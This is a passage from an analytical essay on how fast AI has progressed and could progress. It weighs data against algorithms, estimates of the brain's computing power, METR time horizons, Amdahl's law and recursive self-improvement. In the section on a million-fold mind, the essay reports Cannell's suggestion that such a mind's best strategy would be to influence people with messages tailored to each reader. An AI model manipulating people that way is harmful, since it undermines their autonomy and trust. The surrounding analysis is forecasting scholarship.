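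The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times more. Ho objects that the conclusions depend on extending the trends by a factor of 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also say that LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers.

Even if the extrapolation is right, the rate of progress depends on the baseline. One example is a series of modern transformers trained on growing budgets, each with a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant 2-fold advantage.

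### How much of the progress is better data?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after accounting for computation. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues against the name because much of that improvement comes from better training text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this using one published training method and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, researchers had trained a program to pick the pages that most improve a model.

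Using the newest method and text together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year. That is about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold from multiplying 12 by 3.7. The annual gain is also well below the other estimates, but Patel and Han give good reasons to expect a low figure from small models. Many recent methods help only at large scale, while careful filtering probably helps small models most, because poor text uses up their limited capacity.

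This matters for premise 4, which concerns procedures for learning and inference. Better training data lets the same procedure learn faster, just as better reading material would help a person. If most of the measured gain comes from data, the headline figures overstate how fast AI's learning algorithms have improved. The gains from filtering will also run out eventually, since most of these datasets are drawn from the same web archive.

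### Why chips and algorithms cannot be separated

The transformer is an example of a new method whose advantage depends on hardware. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, so processing a single text leaves most of a GPU idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so it makes much better use of a chip with thousands of parallel circuits. FLOP counts don't include this advantage, which would have been much smaller in 2000, when ordinary processors did a few operations at a time.

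Using more hardware also depends on better algorithms. As networks grow, the corrections to their weights can become uncontrollably large or shrink to almost nothing, and the model may no longer fit in memory. Patel and Han argue that better methods contributed mainly by removing such obstacles. Without these methods, developers could not have used a million times more computation, yet the studies would attribute most of the resulting improvement to hardware.

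Some advances belong equally to chips and algorithms. Number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Chipmakers had to build circuits for the shorter numbers, and AI researchers had to learn how to train networks that tolerate them. By 2025, little precision was left to remove.

Researchers also need large computers to discover which methods work. Kaplan's group drew the wrong conclusion about how to divide the budget partly because its experiments were too small. A new design that looks ordinary in a small test may be far better in a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs might even do worse than older ones in small tests but better in large ones. If so, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well.

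What looks like algorithmic progress can come from computation used to train an earlier model. DistilBERT, a language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with only 3% of its training computation. But BERT had to be trained first, and the 3% doesn't include the computation used to train it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tried to separate the effects by comparing developers. Computation at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But the computation needed to reach a given ability differed by up to 61-fold between developers, so the best methods may be well ahead of those that studies of published techniques can measure.

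### Is there a ceiling at the brain's level?

Cannell predicted that algorithms would contribute most at first and then only constant factors. Progress within the transformer era partly fits this, since the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested provided a small constant factor. But researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, six years after Cannell wrote and after decades of work on neural networks. It seems to have changed how steeply error falls as computation increases. Another such change may or may not be possible. The improvements since 2024 also come largely from training models to reason, which these studies hardly cover.

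Algorithms could have improved this fast even if the brain's were the best possible, because AI started so far below the brain. Suppose that the cortical algorithm is the best possible, and that the methods of 2014 needed a billion times as much computation to do the same work. After a 22,000-fold improvement, they would still need about 45,000 times as much. Progress so far could have been the same if the best possible algorithm were a million times better than the cortex's. The two cases would differ only as machines approached the brain's efficiency, when progress would slow if the cortical algorithm were the best possible. Machines are still thousands of times worse than a child at learning from limited text.

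Ordinary chips also have a limit. If it is about 200 times the H100's energy efficiency, efficiency gains of 40% a year would reach it by about 2038, though uncertainty about the limit puts the date anywhere from 2033 to 2043. Premise 4 holds only if algorithms stop improving before then or unconventional hardware takes over. More spending cannot make up for the lost efficiency gains for long, since another 16-fold rise would take spending to nearly $4 trillion a year.

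## Did matching the brain's computing power bring human-level AI?

Matching the brain's computing power did not bring human-level AI, at least not by itself. The usual central estimate of that power is about 10^15 FLOP/s. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, when AI was still poor at recognising everyday objects in photographs. AI reached expert level at some tasks in the mid-2020s. By then, developers were training single models with hundreds of times as much computation as a brain performs in its first twenty years, and they had found much better ways to use that computation.

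### From the retina to the whole brain

If AI lacks only hardware, human-level ability should arrive soon after machines match the brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected roughly this, because AI programs had tended to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers.

He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each such report:

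10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10^14 instructions per second to match it. He expected computers that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom also started from estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033.

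Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

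Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume is also questionable, because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and learns less. The multiplier could be from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

### Counting spikes

That range of multipliers comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated the question for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons. With the figures for synapses and activity from *Brain Efficiency*, and an allowance of 10 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, the calculation is

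2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.5 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 10^15 FLOP/s

Carlsmith allowed for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and, in effect, 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

The last of the three numbers is the hardest to estimate. Weighting a signal and adding it to a total takes only two operations, but neurons also learn and respond to slower chemical signals. Carlsmith's best guess was that these processes would not add much. Cannell agreed with the central figure but thought the range was far too wide. He allowed 1 to 10 operations per spike, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, and argued that the brain doesn't have enough energy to do much more. He made this energy argument only for conventional, irreversible machines.

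Carlsmith's second method starts from an artificial network that does a task the brain also does. One such network uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify an image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle guess was that the network does what 1% of the visual cortex does, and that doing it as well as the brain would take 100 times the computation. He called his guesses for these two adjustments "very made-up". If the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, the estimate for the whole brain is between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

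His third method estimates an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s before reaching the Landauer limit. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain may compute in ways that erase far fewer bits. The fourth method, which Carlsmith did not examine in detail, uses the brain's internal communication.

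He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10%. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Measuring communication instead

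Arithmetic may be the wrong thing to count, since large computers spend much of their time and energy moving data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. An edge is a connection in a network, and a supercomputer's score is the number of connections it can follow per second while searching a huge random network. For a brain, the equivalent is the number of times per second that a spike crosses a synapse:

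(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

In November 2014, the best supercomputer reached 0.23 × 10^14, just inside this range. Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour, and AI Impacts expected the price to fall below $100 per hour within seven to fourteen years.

That forecast looks reasonable. If following a connection means reading one byte from memory, an H100 can follow 3.35 × 10^12 connections per second, so matching the brain takes between 5 and 190 H100s. At $2.50 per hour each, they cost about $13 to $480 per hour. The real cost would be higher, because chips read scattered data much more slowly than data stored in order.

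### Running a mind and training one

A computer that can run a human-level mind still needs the right weights, and finding them takes much more computation than running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games against itself to learn Go. Moravec made this distinction in 1998, when he suggested that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into each robot.

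A simple estimate of the computation needed for training is the amount a brain performs while growing up. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by age 20.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates of the computation needed to train such an AI was the amount a human brain does in a lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP. Another was the amount all nervous systems did over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.

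Between these extremes, Cotra considered a network that would take about 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, and used scaling trends to estimate how much training it would need. The answer depended heavily on how long it takes to get feedback on the network's performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that runs a business might not get any for months, so each round of feedback takes far more computation. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending, and arrived at even odds by about 2050.

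Cannell made a much more optimistic but conditional forecast in 2022. *Brain Efficiency* states that "if we only knew the remaining secrets of the brain", about 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in a month or less for about $1 million. The arithmetic is sound. A leading GPU of the time could do about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 1,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, slightly more than a brain does in twenty years. The GPUs could run 1,000 copies at once, all contributing to the same weights, and in that month the copies would gain a combined 1,000 months of experience, or 83 years.

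Nobody has tested Cannell's forecast, because nobody knows the secrets. But even his forecast implies that the world already had enough hardware for human-level AI in 2022 and lacked only the algorithm. He estimates that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 alone had the computing power of 5 million brains. Hardware might still provide most of the gains beyond human level, though.

### When the machines caught up

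IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, in 2008. By 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was about 400 times as fast as that estimate. In 2022, a single chip, the H100, reached about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. Comparing low-precision computing with the brain is probably fair, since the average synapse stores only about 5 bits.

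Moravec's forecast for cheap computers also came true in 2022, at least for speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, cost $1,600 and did over 10^14 operations per second at low precision. But Moravec had estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10^14 bytes of memory, one for each synapse, and the card has 24 billion bytes, about 1/4,000 of that.

Training runs matched the computation in twenty years of brain activity in about 2021 and quickly passed it. The table uses OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4. The last row assumes that the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year.

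| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of a brain's first 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 30 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 800 |
| Largest runs of late 2026 (extrapolated) | 4 × 10^27 | 6,000 |

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

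The nonprofit METR measures a model's *time horizon* on software tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

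The number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. For the November figure, that would give a range of 12 to 62 hours. The rate of growth hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can do are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

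METR also explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less. Ordinary work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from METR's results the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, and compared it with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

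Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models' test designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly below standard a year earlier.

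Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade its staff. In October, the leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

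AI in late 2026 is therefore much better than most people at some kinds of expert work and worse than an ordinary professional at others. There is no single date on which it reached human level, so any forecast of that date is hard to score.

### What the timing implies

The computing power needed to run a brain was a poor guide to when AI would become capable, since supercomputers had that much about fifteen years before AI could do much expert work. A better guide was the total computation a brain does in its first twenty years. Large training runs matched that total in 2021, and strong performance on expert tasks followed within about five years.

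This success is less impressive than it looks, because training budgets have grown so quickly. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000. The computation used in the largest training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, so it increases by that factor in about six years, and even a badly wrong estimate of the brain's power changes the predicted date by only a few years. The price of computation falls much more slowly. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a 10,000-fold improvement takes 33 years, so forecasts like Moravec's depend far more on an accurate estimate of the brain's power.

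Better algorithms were also necessary. If methods became 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run like Grok 4's would have taken at least 10^31 FLOP with 2014 methods. A million H100s working at full speed would need over 300 years to do that. The estimate may be far too high, but even if the true gain was only 220-fold, the run would take the same chips more than three years.

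Cotra's forecast depended on this too. She had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but later estimates put the halving time at about eight months. By 2022 she had moved her date for even odds earlier, to about 2040. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. She raised the forecast to over 100 hours, but METR's November figure was 27 hours, closer to her first forecast.

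The evidence for the hardware route is mixed. Today's models learn less from each example than people do, and developers have made up for this with enormous amounts of text and computation. That fits the idea that more hardware can produce human ability with algorithms no better than the brain's. But the algorithms of 2011 could not have made good use of so much hardware.

AI also did not have to match the brain in every respect. In 2022, Cannell inferred from the trends for GPT models that rough human parity on benchmarks would require slightly more than 10^14 weights and a similar number of tokens. Training such a model would take at least 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 15 times the compute extrapolated for the largest runs of late 2026. Yet models have already outscored most people on many benchmarks.

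Running a model can take less computation than the brain estimates suggest. By Erdil's figures, a leading model in 2024 that wrote 50 tokens per second used between 0.5% and 5% of the central estimate for the brain. Carlsmith allowed for this in his comparison with the bridge. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s was meant to be enough for everything a brain can do, and a machine that only writes and reasons in text may need much less.

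## What would faster or more numerous minds achieve?

Faster or more numerous minds would do far more thinking, but most projects would speed up much less, because they also depend on experiments, tools and other people. If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, doing it a million times faster would make the whole project only about ten times faster. How quickly AI would progress beyond human level also depends on how far it can improve its own algorithms without more chips, and researchers disagree about that.

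### Speed, copies and size

Even if no algorithm can beat the brain's, better hardware could run a mind faster, run more copies of it, or run a larger network. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three kinds of system that would far outperform people. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Faster chips lead towards speed superintelligence and more chips towards collective superintelligence, but it is less clear what larger networks would bring.

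Speed can make up for some lack of quality, but only on problems that the slower mind would have solved eventually. The home chess programs of 1997 could have matched a champion if given enough time per move. But in 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life.

Extra copies help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose n minds each estimate the same quantity with a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two of their errors is c. The variance of their average is

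σ² × (c + (1 − c) / n)

If the minds' errors are independent, their correlation c is 0, and averaging a million minds makes the typical error 1,000 times smaller. If c is 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by at most 29%, however many minds there are. Copies of one network share its systematic errors, so a million of them may judge a hard question little better than a few would, but they can still divide up work.

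Cannell thinks it takes 1,000 GPUs to hold one brain-sized network. Those GPUs can run 1,000 copies of it, but only at about human speed. A million GPUs would run about a million copies, still at that speed. For this reason, Cannell expects neuromorphic hardware to eventually outcompete GPUs. He imagines it running 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed for the price of running 1,000 copies of a single mind on GPUs.

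### Would a larger network be smarter?

A larger network running the same algorithm would probably be smarter if it also had more to learn from. In the scaling law for language models, one part of the error depends on the network's size and another on the amount of training data. Suppose both parts are 0.1, and the first is inversely proportional to the cube root of the network's size. Making the network 1,000 times as large then reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Without more data, further growth can reduce it by at most another 0.01. Many copies of the network can help by gathering experience at the same time and pooling what they learn in one set of weights.

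Human evolution also suggests that brain size matters. Our brains are about three times as large as expected from the usual primate body plan, and Steven Byrnes points out that relatively little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets. Brain size cannot explain all of this, since language also lets each generation build on the last.

Size doesn't explain the differences between people either. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* argued that the mathematician John von Neumann was orders of magnitude more productive than others while using hardly any more energy, so ordinary brains must be far from optimal. Cannell denied that von Neumann's abilities showed so large a difference. He had cited von Neumann only as an example of someone whose brain had learned unusually efficient ways to calculate. Still, if similar brains can differ this much in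 what they achieve, an AI developer might gain a lot by copying the best mind instead of an average one.

Premise 2, that the cortical algorithm is the best possible or near it, doesn't limit machines to human-quality thinking, because a machine could run that algorithm on a network much larger than a skull could hold.

### A gigahertz computer at a kilohertz

In his 2011 post, Cannell calculated that a million-fold mind would live through a year every 30 seconds, and he described how slow everything else would seem to it. A workstation that ticks a billion times per second would tick only 1,000 times per second of the mind's own time. Compiling a simple program (translating it into instructions the machine can run) would feel like it took a year. A smooth picture would require about 60 million frames per second, which no graphics card can produce, so Cannell imagined the mind sitting in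 a dark room with a very slow terminal. A fast internet connection would feel like a dial-up modem, and a colleague's three-second sentence would seem to last five weeks.

Cannell concluded that such a mind would be poorly placed to do engineering or programming, but could master many subjects by reading and could write a book every 30 seconds, or about a million a year. Cannell thought its best strategy would be to influence people with messages written for each reader. But people would still read at their usual speed, so someone who reads one book a week would read only 52 of those books in a year.

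Commenters replied that Cannell had underestimated the speed of the mind's tools. The technology that allowed such a large parallel brain would also allow much larger parallel processors, and the mind would have centuries of its own time to write programs for them. It could also use many ordinary computers at once. One commenter thought it could do the work of a team of programmers and lose almost no time to coordination, since one mind would know what every part of the program was for. This is a good reply for work that can be divided into many pieces, but a calculation whose steps must be done in order would still run only as fast as the chip.

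### Amdahl's law

Engineers have a formula for how much a whole task gains when only part of it gets faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument behind it in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction p of the original time goes on the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a project of 100 days in which people spend 90 days thinking and 10 days waiting for experiments. If thought runs a million times faster, the 90 days shrink to about 8 seconds, but the 10 days remain, so the project finishes ten times sooner.

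The table gives the overall speedup for several kinds of project. The speeds of 15 and 400 are multiples of a typist's speed, and roughly match how fast large language models now write.

| Share of the project that is thought | Thought 15 times faster | Thought 400 times faster | Thought a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 13 | 80 | 100 |
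| 99.9% | 15 | 290 | 1,000 |

For a project that is 90% thought, thinking 15 times faster brings more than half of the possible gain, and going from 400 times faster to a million times faster adds almost nothing. Component speeds as high as those in Cannell's argument matter only for work that is nearly all thought, such as pure mathematics. Faster thinking would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

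The formula applies to copies too, with p as the share of the work that copies can divide among themselves and s as the number of copies. Suppose that half of the 90 days of thinking consists of steps that must follow one another. A million copies could share the other 45 days, but the project would still take 55 days, only 1.8 times as fast as before. Copies are more useful for running many projects at once, though a million projects would need a million sets of laboratory equipment.

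The calculation's weakness is that it assumes a project always needs the same experiments. A mind with years to think between experiments could plan them better, learn more from each result, or replace some with simulations. It might also design faster instruments. All of these would reduce the 10 days, though nobody knows by how much.

### How much room is there above human level?

Cannell thinks AI would rise more slowly if the brain is efficient. In *Brain Efficiency*, he reasons that if the brain were a million times less energy-efficient than practical limits allow, chips could still improve a million-fold after matching it. He estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at the normal pace, though AI might make it happen much faster. But if the brain is already near those limits, matching it will use up most of the possible improvement and leave little for a sudden rise.

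A million-fold gain in two decades would require efficiency to double every year. At the recent rate of 40% a year, it would take about 41 years. Cannell's low estimate of the remaining room for improvement depends on his disputed account of energy. If conventional chips can still become 200 times more efficient, there is more room than he thought, though far less than a million-fold.

He sees the argument as a reason to expect human-level AI soon, because a brain that uses its energy efficiently cannot be doing much more computation than current GPUs. But he expects a slower rise afterwards.

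Critics answered that energy efficiency is the wrong measure. Birds travel a long way on few calories, but jet fuel is cheap, and someone flying from New York to London cares more about the time than the calories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a similar point about cost. Cannell had estimated that each brain-sized mind on GPUs would need about $2,000 of power and cooling a year, and that renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year. At $20,000 each, $60 billion a year would rent three million of them. Kokotajlo thought that once minds slightly below human level cost this little, further research would soon produce minds above human level at the same price. On this view, developers can buy more chips even if each chip is no more efficient than before.

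This seems right about collective superintelligence. Cannell's reply was about speed, since more GPUs cannot make one brain-sized mind think 1,000 times faster. Both points can be true. Amdahl's law suggests that neither millions of copies nor a large speedup would accelerate every kind of work equally.

### What if software is the last obstacle?

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, argued that the pace depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle to human-level AI. If researchers know the right algorithm but computers are too weak, the first human-level machine will be very expensive, and others will follow as prices fall. If the first costs $10 million a year to run and that cost halves every 2.5 years, it will take almost 17 years to fall to $100,000, which would give people time to adjust.

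Suppose computers are powerful enough but nobody knows the algorithm. Chips keep getting cheaper while researchers search for it. Whoever finds it can immediately run it on all the hardware they can get, either as a huge number of copies or as a few very fast or very large minds. Researchers call this surplus computing power an *overhang*. A longer search makes the change more abrupt because more computing power is available when it ends.

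Byrnes took this possibility to an extreme in 2025. He accepts that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, as premise 1 holds, but thinks AI researchers haven't discovered it yet. He guesses that once they do, a single gaming GPU will be able to run a human-level mind at human speed and even train one from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022.

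He also expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superhuman. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Byrnes therefore guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. Engineers could then scale up the network, speed it up, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

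One commenter's serious objection to the single GPU is that a gaming card has thousands of times too little memory for all the brain's connections, so Byrnes would have to show that a human-level mind needs only a tiny fraction of them. Another commenter noted that several quite different network designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests a shared limit. A third replied that the limit might come from the general approach these designs share, so a different approach could still avoid it.

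Byrnes also wrote that language models are naturally limited to existing human knowledge. That now looks wrong for mathematics, where models have helped solve problems whose answers were not in any human text. His own test of general ability is harder. It requires an AI to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

If Byrnes is right, premise 4 fails before human level, because one new algorithm would achieve what years of building larger computers had not. But above human level, much of the rise he describes comes from hardware.

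Yudkowsky expects large gains from both faster hardware and better algorithms, because he thinks the brain is far from the physical limits of computation and its methods of thought leave a lot of room for improvement. He has also emphasised that AI could take over AI research, where he considers human minds and institutions very inefficient. Byrnes agrees that this would speed up progress, but he thinks it would come too late to matter much, since an AI that good at research would already be good at nearly everything else.

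### Can AI improve algorithms without more chips?

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI. Many researchers and entrepreneurs expect it to make AI's abilities rise very suddenly, but Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. New chips take years to design and factories take years to build, so a sudden rise would have to come mainly from algorithms.

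Suppose that AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes under 7. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 48 months. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down.

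The doublings cannot actually reach infinity, and premise 2 would set one possible limit. If the cortical algorithm is close to the best possible, the doublings must end near the brain's efficiency, and machines could then extend their lead only through better hardware. The doublings could continue far past that point if much better algorithms exist.

The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But AI researchers learn which methods work by training networks, and the chips available for these experiments stay the same. Economists describe this with a formula for combining two inputs:

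progress = (a × C^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

C is the computation available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, each relative to today. The weight a reflects how important experiments are, and r reflects how easily thinking can replace them. With C at 1, a at 0.5 and L at a million, progress is only twice as fast as today if r is −1. If r is −0.2, it is 24 times as fast, and no amount of thinking could make it more than 32 times as fast. As r approaches 0, the speedup approaches 1,000 times, and more thinking could increase it without limit. When r is −1, the formula is Amdahl's law again, with 1 − a as the share of thought.

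The answer therefore depends on r, which the data do not settle. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace computation at four leading AI developers. One version of their model implied that researchers substitute well for computation. Another, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, implied that they substitute poorly.

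### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs less computation to make the same discovery. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post on measuring this skill in language models, therefore describes it as a multiplier on computation. The "AI 2027" scenario, which the post quotes, predicts that without better choices of experiments, progress would soon be slowed by hardware shortages and long waits for results.

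*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as that attempt, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

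With r at −1 in the formula, this would raise the ceiling on progress from 2 to 4.6 times today's speed, because the same hardware would do the work of 2.3 times as much. But the 2.3 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The experiments were also tiny by the standards of leading developers, and small experiments have misled researchers before about what works at large scale.

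The rate of improvement depends on how one measures it. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency with computation has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be correct, because a modest gain in scores can look like a large gain in efficiency. For example, if doubling the computation raises a score by only 2 points, a model that scores 4 points higher is as good as one with four times the computation.

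*TasteVal* also gives the model its research problem, and models seem weaker at choosing one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind on specific methods. This test penalises originality, since an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would not match anything. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work and found a similar weakness. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

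### Is AI research already speeding up?

Google DeepMind has made statements that seem to conflict. In October 2026, it reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computation and investment. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in its recent gains and faster releases, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability Advancements*.

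Both statements can be true if improvements are getting harder to find, because AI could then do a growing share of the research while overall progress continues at its usual rate. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace of progress because it compares measurements over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success to a newspaper.

The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share alone would raise the pace to 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times what it was. If computation is a bottleneck, that speedup requires much more than 1.7 times as much thinking. In the formula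 with r at −1 and equal weights, it requires 5.7 times as much.

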